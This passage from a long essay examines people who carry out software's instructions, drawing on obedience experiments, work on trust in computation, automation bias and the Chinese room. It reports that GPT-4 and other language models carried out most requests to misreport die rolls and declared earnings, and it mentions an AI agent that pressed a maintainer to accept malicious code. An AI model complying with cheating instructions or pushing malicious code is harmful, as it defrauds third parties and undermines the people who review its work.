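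This matters a lot for operators. By the third hour, the delegates in Dneprov's stadium were doing their sums automatically. If binding had been weak at that point, it could have been because they were following Zarubin's rules, the work had become routine, or the numbers they passed on meant nothing to them. The same ambiguity would arise in an experiment on experienced warehouse staff.

The experiments on orders partly answer these objections. In the better ones, people press the same keys and hear the same tones whether they choose or obey, and the effect of each key is equally predictable. Choosing also takes thought, so the freedom to choose is not quite the only difference, contrary to what Caspar and colleagues argue. In their 2021 experiment, people in a brain scanner responded in 1.06 seconds on average under orders and 1.28 seconds when they decided for themselves. Differences in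 attention or effort could account for some of the change in time estimates.

In the same experiment, orders had no average effect on binding among the 25 people in the scanner, whose average score was 73 milliseconds for free choices and 74 under orders. Among the 25 who did the task outside the scanner, the average fell from 192 to 176. Individuals in the scanner varied widely, and some kept or increased their binding when they obeyed. These people also tended to show more activity in the medial frontal gyrus, a region that may help with planning voluntary actions. Some of the variation must be noise, because each person made only 48 judgements per condition, and the correlation with brain activity needs to be repeated because it comes from only 25 people. Still, the average losses in the other studies don't show that everyone who follows an order is affected.

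People's ratings of their own experience changed more consistently than binding did. Even in the scanner study, where binding did not change, people rated their responsibility under orders at well under half the level for free choices. In the online study, participants rated their autonomy at 6.0 out of 9 when they chose and 2.5 when they could not. People might lower such ratings to excuse themselves, a problem binding was meant to rule out, but this is unlikely to explain the ratings from the students with the motorised arms, who had harmed nobody. It seems safe to conclude that people usually feel less responsible when somebody else decides for them. Several experiments, most of them by overlapping teams, provide decent support for the claim that orders also change a deeper, unspoken experience of acting, but that claim depends on a disputed measure.

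### Actions with hidden effects

In all the experiments on orders, the agent knew whether her key would give a shock, take money or do neither, and she could often see the victim. She did not know why she had to give a shock on one trial and not on the next. Participants in the flight simulator also knew the effect of their actions, which was to avoid a collision. The person who walked in circles in front of Porto City Hall for €9 was in almost the opposite position, knowing every step but not the purpose of the walk.

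One condition in the 2018 experiments comes closer to this. Caspar and colleagues randomised the link between the commander's key and the order on the agent's screen, so a commander who pressed "no shock" might cause one. The commanders' average rating of their own responsibility dropped from 90 to 64 per cent, but their time estimates did not reliably change. These commanders still understood the process, knew both possible effects and found out within seconds which had occurred, whereas a RentAHuman worker may never learn what her errand contributed to.

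If the sense of agency depends on predicting results, a person who cannot predict the final result should feel less of it. But hidden effects may make little difference, because operators nearly always have a more immediate result to attend to. A scanner beeps when the worker picks the right item, and Dneprov's narrator heard his shortened number go to the girl in front. If manual work adds to felt control, as the flight simulator results suggest, an operator could feel in charge of her own step while having no feeling either way about the outcome of the whole process.

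An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving everyone the same keypress and tone but telling only half of the participants what the key eventually does. Within each half, some would choose the key and others would follow an instruction. The researchers would need to ask separately about control over the keypress and over its eventual effect, since a single question about "control" would mix the two. They could then reveal the effect, as Zarubin did on the Monday, and ask again. Some participants might disown what they had done, while others might feel responsible for something they hadn't known they were doing.

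## When people refuse a machine's instructions

A process that depends on people's work stops if enough of them refuse to do it. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) quotes the political theorist Hannah Arendt's argument that even a ruler whose main tool is torture needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers might let one man destroy whomever he pleased by pushing a button. Operators who take instructions from software rarely face such extreme situations, but they too can stop a harmful process by refusing, whether the harm is intended or accidental.

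### What refusal requires

An operator can refuse for a moral reason only if she knows what her step contributes to. Dneprov's delegates could not have objected to the sentence they were translating, because they did not know what it said. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) says that an AI agent pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer could read the code and rejected it.

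She also has to judge that the result is wrong, and knowing the facts may not be enough to decide this. Two couriers who know that a parcel contains hunting knives may disagree about whether to deliver it. She must also be able to stop. Participants in the online experiment by Akyüz and colleagues could not do so whenever the recorded voice chose for them.

Even then, her refusal changes the outcome only if nobody else will take her place. RentAHuman has a large surplus of registered workers, so a client could probably find someone else to run an errand that one person turned down.

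### A pay cut for a single parent

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott ran four experiments, with 1,701 participants in total, to test whether people follow unethical instructions more readily from a human supervisor or from an AI one. In the first, 491 people played a human-resources officer at a company in financial trouble. They had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a personal assistant who earned $38,500 and was the single parent of a two-year-old. After their first recommendation, their supervisor told them to cut $4,151, saying that single parents are absent more often. For some participants the supervisor was Alex Davie, a senior specialist, and for others it was CompNet, an AI program. In both cases the supervisor controlled their evaluations and promotions. The participants then made a final recommendation.

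The researchers measured how far each person moved from the first recommendation towards the instruction. Someone who began at $1,000 and ended at $2,000 had moved $1,000 of a possible $3,151, a score of 0.32. The average score was 0.31 with the human supervisor and 0.24 with the AI. At those averages, a person who began at $1,000 would add about $980 to the cut after Davie's instruction and about $760 after CompNet's. Most participants compromised, so these scores are not the share of people who obeyed.

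No real employee lost any pay in that experiment. In the fourth experiment, 320 people recommended a bonus of up to a dollar for a partner they believed to be real, an unemployed single parent with a small child. The supervisor told them to give 8 cents, saying that such parents are tired and distracted. The average score was 0.40 with a human supervisor and 0.29 with an AI. The researchers had made up the partner's profile and revealed this only at the end.

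Lanz and colleagues explain the difference by *perceived mind*, which is how much people credit someone with the ability to plan and to feel. When they described the human supervisor as poor at planning and low in empathy, the score fell to 0.26, about the same as the AI's 0.27. A human supervisor described as good at both scored 0.42. But in another experiment, participants obeyed an AI with a human-sounding voice and supposed emotions no more than a plainly mechanical one, although they did credit it with more of a mind. The explanation therefore fits human supervisors better than AI ones. The researchers acknowledge that participants may also have assumed that Davie knew something about Williams that a program could not.

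An exploratory analysis suggested that the difference was largest among people who usually obey their superiors without dissent. If other studies confirm this, the habit of obeying a boss may not carry over fully to software. But all four experiments used unethical instructions, so they can't show whether participants objected to the discrimination or would have given less weight to any instruction from a program.

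### A robot in the experimenter's place

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, found no such difference. They adapted Milgram's experiment so that twenty people took orders from a professor and twenty from a humanoid robot. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that the shock generator had ten buttons and stopped at 150 volts, the limit researchers now observe for ethical reasons. In each group 18 people, or 90 per cent, pressed all ten. Two people refused the professor, at buttons 7 and 9, and two refused the robot, both at button 8. Milgram's figure of 65 per cent is for a much higher voltage, so the higher figure here does not show that people have become more obedient.

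The two sets of results are compatible. Detecting a difference as small as the one Lanz and colleagues found takes around two hundred people in each group, and the robot study had twenty. Nearly everyone also obeys in this short version of Milgram's procedure. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) again found that 90 per cent of people in the usual role (36 out of 40) went to the end. If the true rate of obedience to the robot had been 80 per cent, the expected difference between the groups would have been only two people.

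The situations also differed. A person who recommends a pay cut can give the supervisor part of what he wants, but a person told to press a button can only press it or refuse. The laboratory participants had the robot with them, the demands rose in small steps, and they may have assumed that the university approved of the robot's instructions. People could easily obey a machine somewhat less than a person and still obey it a great deal.

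A later experiment by an overlapping team left more room for a difference to appear. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) had either a person or a humanoid robot supervise dull work. They report that 63 per cent obeyed the robot and 75 per cent the human, and that people worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. Lanz and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, though the work in this experiment was boring rather than harmful.

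### Requests to cheat

The people in these studies received instructions from machines. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared how people and machines carry out instructions. They asked 390 people to write instructions for reporting ten die rolls. The writer earned one cent for each spot reported, so a false six paid three times as much as a true two. Another 975 people acted as agents, who read the instructions, saw the true rolls and reported a number for each. Agents could earn 5 cents for every report that matched what the writer wanted, so honesty could cost them money.

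When the writer of the instructions wanted a six reported for every die roll, about half of the human agents reported the true rolls instead. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that people fully complied with 42 per cent of these requests, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with 93 per cent. In a second task, 869 human agents declared somebody else's earnings, on which a 35 per cent tax went to the Red Cross. When asked to declare nothing, 26 per cent of people and 61 per cent of machine agents did so. The difference in the die-roll task remained when the researchers gave people the instructions meant for machines and gave machines the instructions meant for people.

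Three other language models also complied with most requests for full cheating. A sentence at the end of the request that flatly forbade misreporting reduced compliance more than a general reminder about fairness did. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave.

The human agents could see that the report would be false and could refuse by typing a different number. Nobody was watching them or threatening to dismiss them, and the most they could lose was 50 cents. A worker who could lose her job may comply more often, so the study is better evidence that informed people can act as a check than of how often they would do so at work.

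Köbis and colleagues also found that people can ask for dishonesty without spelling it out. About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls. When they could set a program's goal on a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. A human operator given an equally vague goal has less to object to than one told to "report a six every time". In a separate study, participants who saw agents' past reports before choosing one preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. Clients who can choose this way may never give the task to people who would refuse it.

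### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a process needs *n* people, each of whom knows what it is for, and a single refusal stops it. If each person independently refuses with probability *r*, the probability that the process will finish is (1 − *r*)^*n*. With five people and a refusal rate of 50 per cent, that is about 3 per cent. With a refusal rate of 10 per cent, as in the Polish robot study, it is about 59 per cent.

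If none of the five people knows what the steps add up to, nobody has a moral reason to refuse, and they complete the process every time. If one of them knows and refuses half the time, they complete it 50 per cent of the time. An organiser who hides the purpose from four people raises the chance of success from 3 per cent, when all five know, to 50 per cent, without changing anybody's moral views.

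Replacing those who refuse has a similar effect. If the organiser can ask up to *m* people to do each step, a step fails only when all *m* refuse, and the process finishes with probability (1 − *r*^*m*)^*n*. The table gives the results for five steps when half of all people would refuse.

| People available for each step | Chance of completion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 99.5% |

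With unlimited replacements, the chance approaches 100 per cent.

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants in total, of whom 43.6 per cent went on to the highest voltage. Obedience depended on, among other things, how close the participant was to the victim and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey. There is therefore no single refusal rate to put into the formula, and refusals are not independent, because people influence one another. If the first of five people has a one-half chance of refusing and the other four copy that decision, the process has a 50 per cent chance of completion, rather than the roughly 3 per cent it would have if all five decided independently.

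A single refusal may not stop the process. Zarubin's game lost the student from Saratov but still produced a translation with only one wrong word. People can also refuse some steps and do the rest. When Caspar and colleagues had participants relay an experimenter's orders for 30 shocks, participants passed on about 25 on average. Ten of the 40 participants held back some shocks to spare the victim. If a process can tolerate a few gaps, refusals like these may only make it slower or less accurate.

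People who don't know the purpose still sometimes walk out because they are bored, as the student did, or because the secrecy makes them suspicious, so the assumption about ignorance is also too simple. The supply of replacements is always limited. Each new person takes time to find, and anyone who refuses after learning the purpose can warn others, which gives an organiser with something to hide another reason not to explain it.

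### When refusing does harm

The formula also applies to processes that do good. If each of five people has a 10 per cent chance of refusing by mistake, a useful process fails 41 per cent of the time. Operators who know only part of the process are especially likely to make this mistake. A technician might be alarmed to discover that her laboratory grows tetanus bacteria for their toxin, but manufacturers inactivate that toxin to make the tetanus vaccine. Some good processes depend on the operators' ignorance. In a blinded drug trial, the nurses don't know which patients receive the drug and which a dummy pill, and a nurse who insisted on finding out could spoil the result.

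A dislike of taking orders from software can add to these mistakes. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* reports, from four experiments, that people resist monitoring by an algorithm more than monitoring by a person. The forms of resistance it examined included criticising the monitoring and doing less work. People may have good reasons to object to such monitoring, but a worker who slows down because an algorithm is timing her does so whether the work is harmful or useful. If the reluctance Lanz and colleagues measured comes partly from this dislike, it would also make people slower to follow an AI system that correctly told them to leave a building.

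More refusal therefore helps only if operators refuse harmful instructions more often than harmless ones. To tell the two apart, operators need to know the purpose of the work. But explanations can be false, and the clients with the most to hide have the strongest reason to invent convincing ones. A courier who asks an AI agent what is in a parcel may get a prompt, sensible answer and still have to decide whether to believe it.

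## Relying on a process one cannot check

The courier who asks an AI agent what is in a parcel usually can't open it to check the answer. People are in a similar position when they step into a lift, read a bank balance or take a pill, and it would be odd to call them all careless. What makes their reliance reasonable depends partly on whether they rely on a person or a process.

### Trust and mere reliance

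To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will work. Most philosophers regard trust as reliance with something added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who trusts another person relies on that person to be both competent and willing, and is open to betrayal. The philosopher Annette Baier held that the possibility of betrayal, rather than just disappointment, distinguishes trust from mere reliance. A driver whose brakes fail has reason to resent a mechanic who took her money and never looked at them, but not to resent the brakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. An employer who tracks every item a warehouse worker scans would be an example.

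An operator can rely on a program while distrusting the company behind it. A courier firm's routing app may find the quickest way across town even if the firm cheats its couriers. Honest engineers can also write a program that fails. Their good will is evidence that they tried to make it work, but only testing or use can show whether they succeeded.

### Believing on someone else's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of a faulty carburettor. He doubts that he could ever obtain the evidence for relativity, because he struggled with first-year calculus. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If an expert has good reasons to believe something, and a layperson has good reasons to think that the expert does, the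 layperson has good reasons to believe it too. The layperson's reasons concern the expert's training and research, and she may be unable to assess or even follow the evidence.

The more a society knows, the smaller the share of that knowledge any one person can check. Hardwig's main argument is that if people could rationally believe only what they had checked, they would become less rational as their society learned more, which is absurd. A patient who reads a little about her heart and overrules her cardiologist has replaced a tested opinion with an untested one. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

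Hardwig accepts that a person who can't judge the evidence may also be unable to judge who the experts are. A patient can ask other doctors about her cardiologist, but then she depends on them as well. Hardwig replies that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. This is true only in subjects where long study improves people's answers.

Hardwig adds that a chain of such appeals "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". De Prony's workers met this condition, since the mathematicians at the top of the workshop had derived the formulas and could explain why the sheets gave logarithms. Nobody has followed all the steps by which a large computer simulation reaches a particular result, so trust in that result fails the condition if possessing the necessary evidence means having followed them all.

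### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reply that nobody needs to have followed a simulation's steps to trust its result. They start from process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Durán and Formanek apply this theory to simulations and call the result *computational reliabilism*. On their view, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

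Goldman's theory doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who calls a method reliable must be able to give reasons, and they describe four sources of such reasons. The strongest is testing, which consists of verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations its designers chose, and validation compares the results with the world. In Dneprov's stadium, verification would mean repeating the delegates' sums, and validation would mean asking someone who reads both languages to compare the Russian sentence with the Portuguese original.

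Agreement between differently built models is another reason to trust their results. Researchers simulated an epidemic in Italy with two models, one of individual people and their contacts and a coarser one of regions linked by travel. The two gave almost the same dates for the peak, but the coarser one had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population affected, which the researchers traced to its assumption that people mix evenly. Both models began from the same initial conditions, so comparing them could not have revealed a mistake in those conditions.

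The other two sources are the past successes and failures of the techniques used to build the simulation, and the judgement of experts. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic, but climate scientists must rely on it more where validation data are scarce.

The checks may depend on opaque processes too. A simulation that needs random numbers, for example, is only as good as the program that generates them. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this series of checks ends. In many cases, though, it can end with an observation anyone can make, such as whether the rain in yesterday's forecast has arrived. Somebody then has evidence, as Hardwig requires, but it is evidence about how often the process is right, not about the steps behind today's forecast.

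A high test score is not always enough to justify relying on a process. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored about 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán argues that nobody should believe its classifications even so, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances that the network did not take into account.

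Computational reliabilism therefore needs both a count of correct answers and the judgment of experts in the subject. Durán does not say how to weigh a good test score against those experts' doubts, so two careful researchers could apply the theory to the same program and reach opposite conclusions.

### When conditions change

A track record comes from past cases, and the next case may be different. Developers usually test a machine-learning model on examples set aside from the same collection as its training data. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, note that models that are impressively accurate in training can fail unexpectedly in real use. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, gives two reasons for this. The first is that training can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently in use. The second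 is that in many fields extreme cases are common enough that even a large test set misses important ones. Because the models are opaque, scientists can rarely tell in advance which conditions will make a given model fail. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but not because of past performance alone.

Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, may be an example. Durán calls it successful in the United States, although he also cites reports that IBM exaggerated the system's abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Durán suggests that an algorithm can be reliable in one place and not in another. The disagreement with local doctors shows that the system's American record could not establish that it would be reliable in those countries, though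 it doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

An operator who doesn't understand a procedure may not notice when changed conditions make its answers wrong. Someone can find the remainder when a binary number is divided by three by moving a finger between the letters A, B and C, as the table directs for each 0 or 1. For 1110, which is 14, the finger correctly ends on C, meaning a remainder of 2. If the sender starts writing the digits in reverse, the same number arrives as 0111 and the finger ends on B, meaning a remainder of 1. The operator has followed the table correctly, a thousand earlier answers were right, and nothing on the sheet looks different, so the operator has no reason to suspect an error.

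Schmidt and Blatt (2026) conclude in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that reliability is a property of the user and the system together. Their example is a rescue robot that draws a map of radiation for police officers searching a suspected bomb laboratory. The current version detects radiation from solid objects, so it could mislead an officer in a room with another kind of contamination. Gamma rays can also mask alpha and beta rays. An officer who knows these limits doesn't have to know how the software draws the map to form true beliefs from it, even when the same map would mislead a colleague who is unaware of them.

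This answers part of the objection, since an operator can learn a list of limits much faster than the theory behind a procedure. But somebody has to know the limits to write the list, and it can't include failures nobody has foreseen. Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to examine both the system and the users' training, with access to the developers' main design choices and expected problems. They also argue that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the harm a false one could do. A map that is right 95 per cent of the time might be good enough for finding a lost dog, but not for sending people into a radioactive room.

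### What a reviewer adds

Organisations that can't inspect a process often ask a person to approve its outputs one by one, and some laws treat this approval as a safeguard. How much such a *reviewer* helps depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer rejects a wrong output, and *f* the chance that she rejects a right one. The error rate among the outputs she approves is then

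*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

If *e* is 5 per cent, 10,000 outputs include 500 wrong ones. A reviewer with a *d* of 60 per cent rejects 300 of these and approves 200. With an *f* of 5 per cent, she also rejects 475 of the 9,500 right outputs and approves 9,025. Her review reduces the share of wrong outputs from 5 per cent to about 2.2 per cent of the 9,225 she approves, but most of the outputs she rejects are right.

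| *d* (rejects wrong outputs) | *f* (rejects right outputs) | Errors among approved outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 5% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 20% | 5.9% |

When *d* equals *f*, the reviewer removes the same proportion of right and wrong outputs, so the error rate among approved outputs does not change. Her review, which rejects one output in five, then works no better than rejecting every fifth output without reading it, though the rejections may make her look conscientious. If *d* is lower than *f*, her review raises the error rate.

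The formula also shows why changed conditions are hard to notice. Suppose *e* rises from 5 to 20 per cent. A reviewer who can tell right from wrong, with *d* at 60 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent, now rejects 16 per cent of outputs instead of about 8, and a manager who watches that figure will see the change. A reviewer whose *d* and *f* are both 20 per cent rejects 20 per cent of outputs whatever the value of *e*.

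### Automation bias, explanations and lost skill

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals with too little scrutiny, and it lowers *d*. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises *f*. Schmidt and Blatt attribute both to users' incomplete or distorted understanding of how a system works.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made the suggested rating wrong in 12 of the 40 cases that followed a short training set. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 and 46 per cent correctly.

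These results give rough values for the formula's *d* and *f*. The inexperienced readers rejected about 20 per cent of right suggestions and corrected about 20 per cent of wrong ones. If correcting a suggestion is treated as the same as rejecting it, their *d* and *f* were almost equal, and they would have added nothing as reviewers. The very experienced readers would have reduced an error rate of 5 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. Both estimates may be slightly too pessimistic, because a reader could also reject a wrong category but choose another wrong one, which doesn't count as a correction. But reviewers at work may meet errors far less often than the readers in this experiment did, and be less alert to them.

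Reviewers may not catch more of a system's errors when its predictions come with explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients from short case histories with chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. Highlighting is a crude kind of explanation. A system that answers questions in words might do better, or it might do worse, since a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

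Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations carried out without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

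A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational. The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference. The doctors were all experienced, so the results don't show how AI affects trainees who have used it from the start. The study also did not measure *d*, because the doctors were searching for adenomas themselves, not checking a program's findings. The study still gives hospitals a reason to test their reviewers' unaided skill from time to time instead of assuming that it lasts.

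### A person who speaks a chatbot's words

Other people also rely on what an operator passes on. A patient who hears a diagnosis from a doctor, or a customer who hears a refusal from a bank clerk, may assume that the speaker has reasons for it, even though the speaker may be reading it from a screen. In Hardwig's terms, the listener takes the speaker to be the expert, or at least to have heard from one.

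Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, studied an extreme case, the *echoborg*, a person whose every word comes from a chatbot. She wears a hidden earpiece and repeats what she hears almost at once, a technique psychologists call speech shadowing. Stanley Milgram had earlier used this technique with human sources. He supplied the words for 11- and 12-year-old children in interviews with teachers, and none of the teachers noticed.

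In the first of three experiments, 41 people typed messages to a chatbot called Cleverbot and to a human stranger, and had to say which was which. Some read the replies as text, and others heard them repeated by two women who sat facing them. All 21 people in the text group identified the human correctly, as did 18 of the 20 in the other group, so the women did not reliably disguise the chatbot. But its average rating for human-likeness was 4.1 out of 10 when the women spoke its replies, compared with 2.1 in the text group, while the stranger's rating did not differ significantly.

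In the second experiment, Corti and Gillespie told 58 people that their conversation partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from Cleverbot. Of the 30 people who read them on a screen, 11 thought a person was pretending, compared with 22 of the 28 who heard them from a woman in the room. When listeners had reason to expect strange remarks from either source, most credited the words to the person they could see.

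The third experiment came closest to ordinary life, because the 41 participants expected to chat with another volunteer and had heard nothing about chatbots. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who had read the replies as text said they seemed to have been talking to a computer, compared with only 3 of the 20 who had met the speaker in person. But 15 of those 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script, and some wondered whether she was very shy or had a disability. The in-person group rated her no more human-like than the text group rated the chatbot, and they felt less comfortable, at 3.4 out of 10 compared with 5.5.

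Hearing the words from a human speaker thus changed listeners' beliefs about who had written them more than it changed their opinion of the words. Listeners noticed that the conversation was going badly and blamed the speaker. Some of their suspicion may have come from knowing that they were in a laboratory, and some from the pauses of several seconds while a researcher typed in what they had said and read the reply into a microphone. The chatbots of 2015 also quickly lost track of a conversation. Current language models do so much less often, so a listener would have fewer reasons to be suspicious.

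None of the experiments measured whether listeners believed what the speaker told them or would have acted on it. Still, they suggest that a listener who meets a person is unlikely to ask whether a machine chose the words. The listener may therefore judge the words by how honest and competent the speaker seems, when the chatbot's error rate would be a better guide. The women in these experiments at least understood the English sentences they repeated, unlike the man in Searle's room, who can't read the answers he hands out.

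## The Chinese room: what the operator's ignorance shows

Searle invented his room to test a claim about computer programs that answered questions about short stories, which Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale University wrote in the 1970s. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. Anyone who reads the story will assume that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's programs could draw the same kind of conclusion because they contained a "script", a store of general information about what happens in restaurants.

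Some researchers said such a program literally understood the story. Searle called this view "strong AI" and thought it was false of Schank's programs and any other program, however good. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

### Two languages in one room

Searle imagines himself in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell it from Japanese. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out when he finds certain shapes in the three batches. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers, but he knows none of this. In time, he gets so good at following the rules, and the people who write them get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from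 a native speaker's.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English. Someone who reads only his answers would find the English and Chinese ones equally good, but he answers the English questions because he knows what the words mean, and the Chinese ones by matching shapes. Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands English better than French, and French better than German. But he says that he understands no Chinese at all, and that a computer running the same program doesn't either.

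### From the operator to everything else

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs the program understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

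Most critics accept that the man in the room would not understand Chinese, but they disagree with Searle about what runs the program. The man can't run it without the rules and the batches of symbols, just as a computer's processor can't run a program without memory. If all these things together run the program, strong AI predicts that the whole arrangement will understand Chinese, and Searle has reported on only one part of it. He still has to argue from "the operator does not understand" to "nothing here understands". Schank's group had also been unclear about what was supposed to understand. The title of one of Schank's papers attributed understanding to the computer, while the text attributed it to the program.

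Copeland (1993), in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, argues that it is a fallacy to infer from the man's failure to understand Chinese that the larger system fails to understand it. Similarly, a company may have sold pyjamas to Korea even though its cleaner never has.

Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, objects to a later version of this comparison, in which a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan but his organisation might. He argues that companies exist in law to hold assets on behalf of individuals, and that nothing similar is true of a man with a rule book. Damper is right about the difference, but Copeland only needs an argument of the same form with a true premise and a false conclusion, and the cleaner example provides one.

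A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, and Copeland thinks Schank's program did not understand its stories. Anyone who believes the room as a whole understands Chinese needs evidence, and a mistake in Searle's reasoning is not evidence that it does. Golovin's objection in Dneprov's story also lacked such evidence.

Defenders of the *systems reply* go further than Copeland does. They accept that the operator doesn't understand Chinese, but hold that the system made up of the operator, the rules, the symbols and his scratch paper understands it. Searle complains that they assume what they should be proving, and Copeland agrees.

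### Memorising the rules

Searle also answers the systems reply directly. He imagines that the man memorises the rules and symbols and does all the work in his head, so that he can leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside the man, yet he still doesn't know that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers. Searle concludes that the system can't understand Chinese either, because it is "just a part of him".

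This fills the gap in the argument only if we accept the general principle that if a person can't do something, no part of him can. Copeland offers a counterexample. Researchers kidnap a man and program a small area of his brain to prove theorems in a branch of logic, with a keyboard for input and a screen for output. The man watches the screen but can't understand it, so part of him can prove theorems that he can't prove himself. Damper calls the story "wildly imaginative and totally implausible", which is fair, but Searle's own story, in which a man memorises a program that can pass for a native speaker, is implausible too. Copeland later gave the more familiar example of catching a cricket ball. Parts of people's brains solve the equations needed to catch it, even in people who couldn't solve them on paper.

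The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block deny that the man becomes the Chinese-speaking system when he memorises the rules. They think the result would be more like a case of multiple personality, with one person who speaks only English and another who speaks only Chinese in the same head. The philosopher John Haugeland argues that Searle has only imagined what it would be like to consciously carry out the operations that produce a second mind. On this view, the man implements that mind without being it, so he can't learn what it understands from his own experience.

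Searle had considered a version of this idea in 1980. He replied that the two supposed subsystems have almost nothing in common, because the English one knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this describes the Chinese subsystem as it seems to the English-speaking man, and Searle's critics deny that the man can tell what that subsystem knows.

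Searle's other reply is harder to answer. He says that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for a mind, his stomach might have one, since digestion can be described as information processing. Defenders of the systems reply need a test that the room passes and a stomach fails. One such test could be whether the system gives sensible answers to questions that nobody prepared for. A stomach would fail it, because an observer would have to invent a code to read digestion as a conversation, and would in effect be writing the conversation himself. Searle would say that sensible answers are at best a sign of understanding, and that the Chinese room shows that a system can give them without understanding.

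A few philosophers hold that the man understands Chinese without knowing it. In *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, Rapaport compares him to a student who follows a list of elementary instructions without knowing that they find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 12 and 18, she writes 6. She is computing greatest common divisors even if she has never heard of them, but people can compute without understanding, as de Prony's workers did.

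Rapaport's other example is a Korean scholar who lectures eloquently on some plays without knowing that they are translations of Shakespeare. The scholar does seem to understand Shakespeare without knowing that he does. But he can explain why the characters act as they do, whereas the man outdoors can explain the Chinese stories only by producing more Chinese that he can't read. If understanding something means grasping it well enough to explain it, the man doesn't understand the stories.

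### Whose answers are they?

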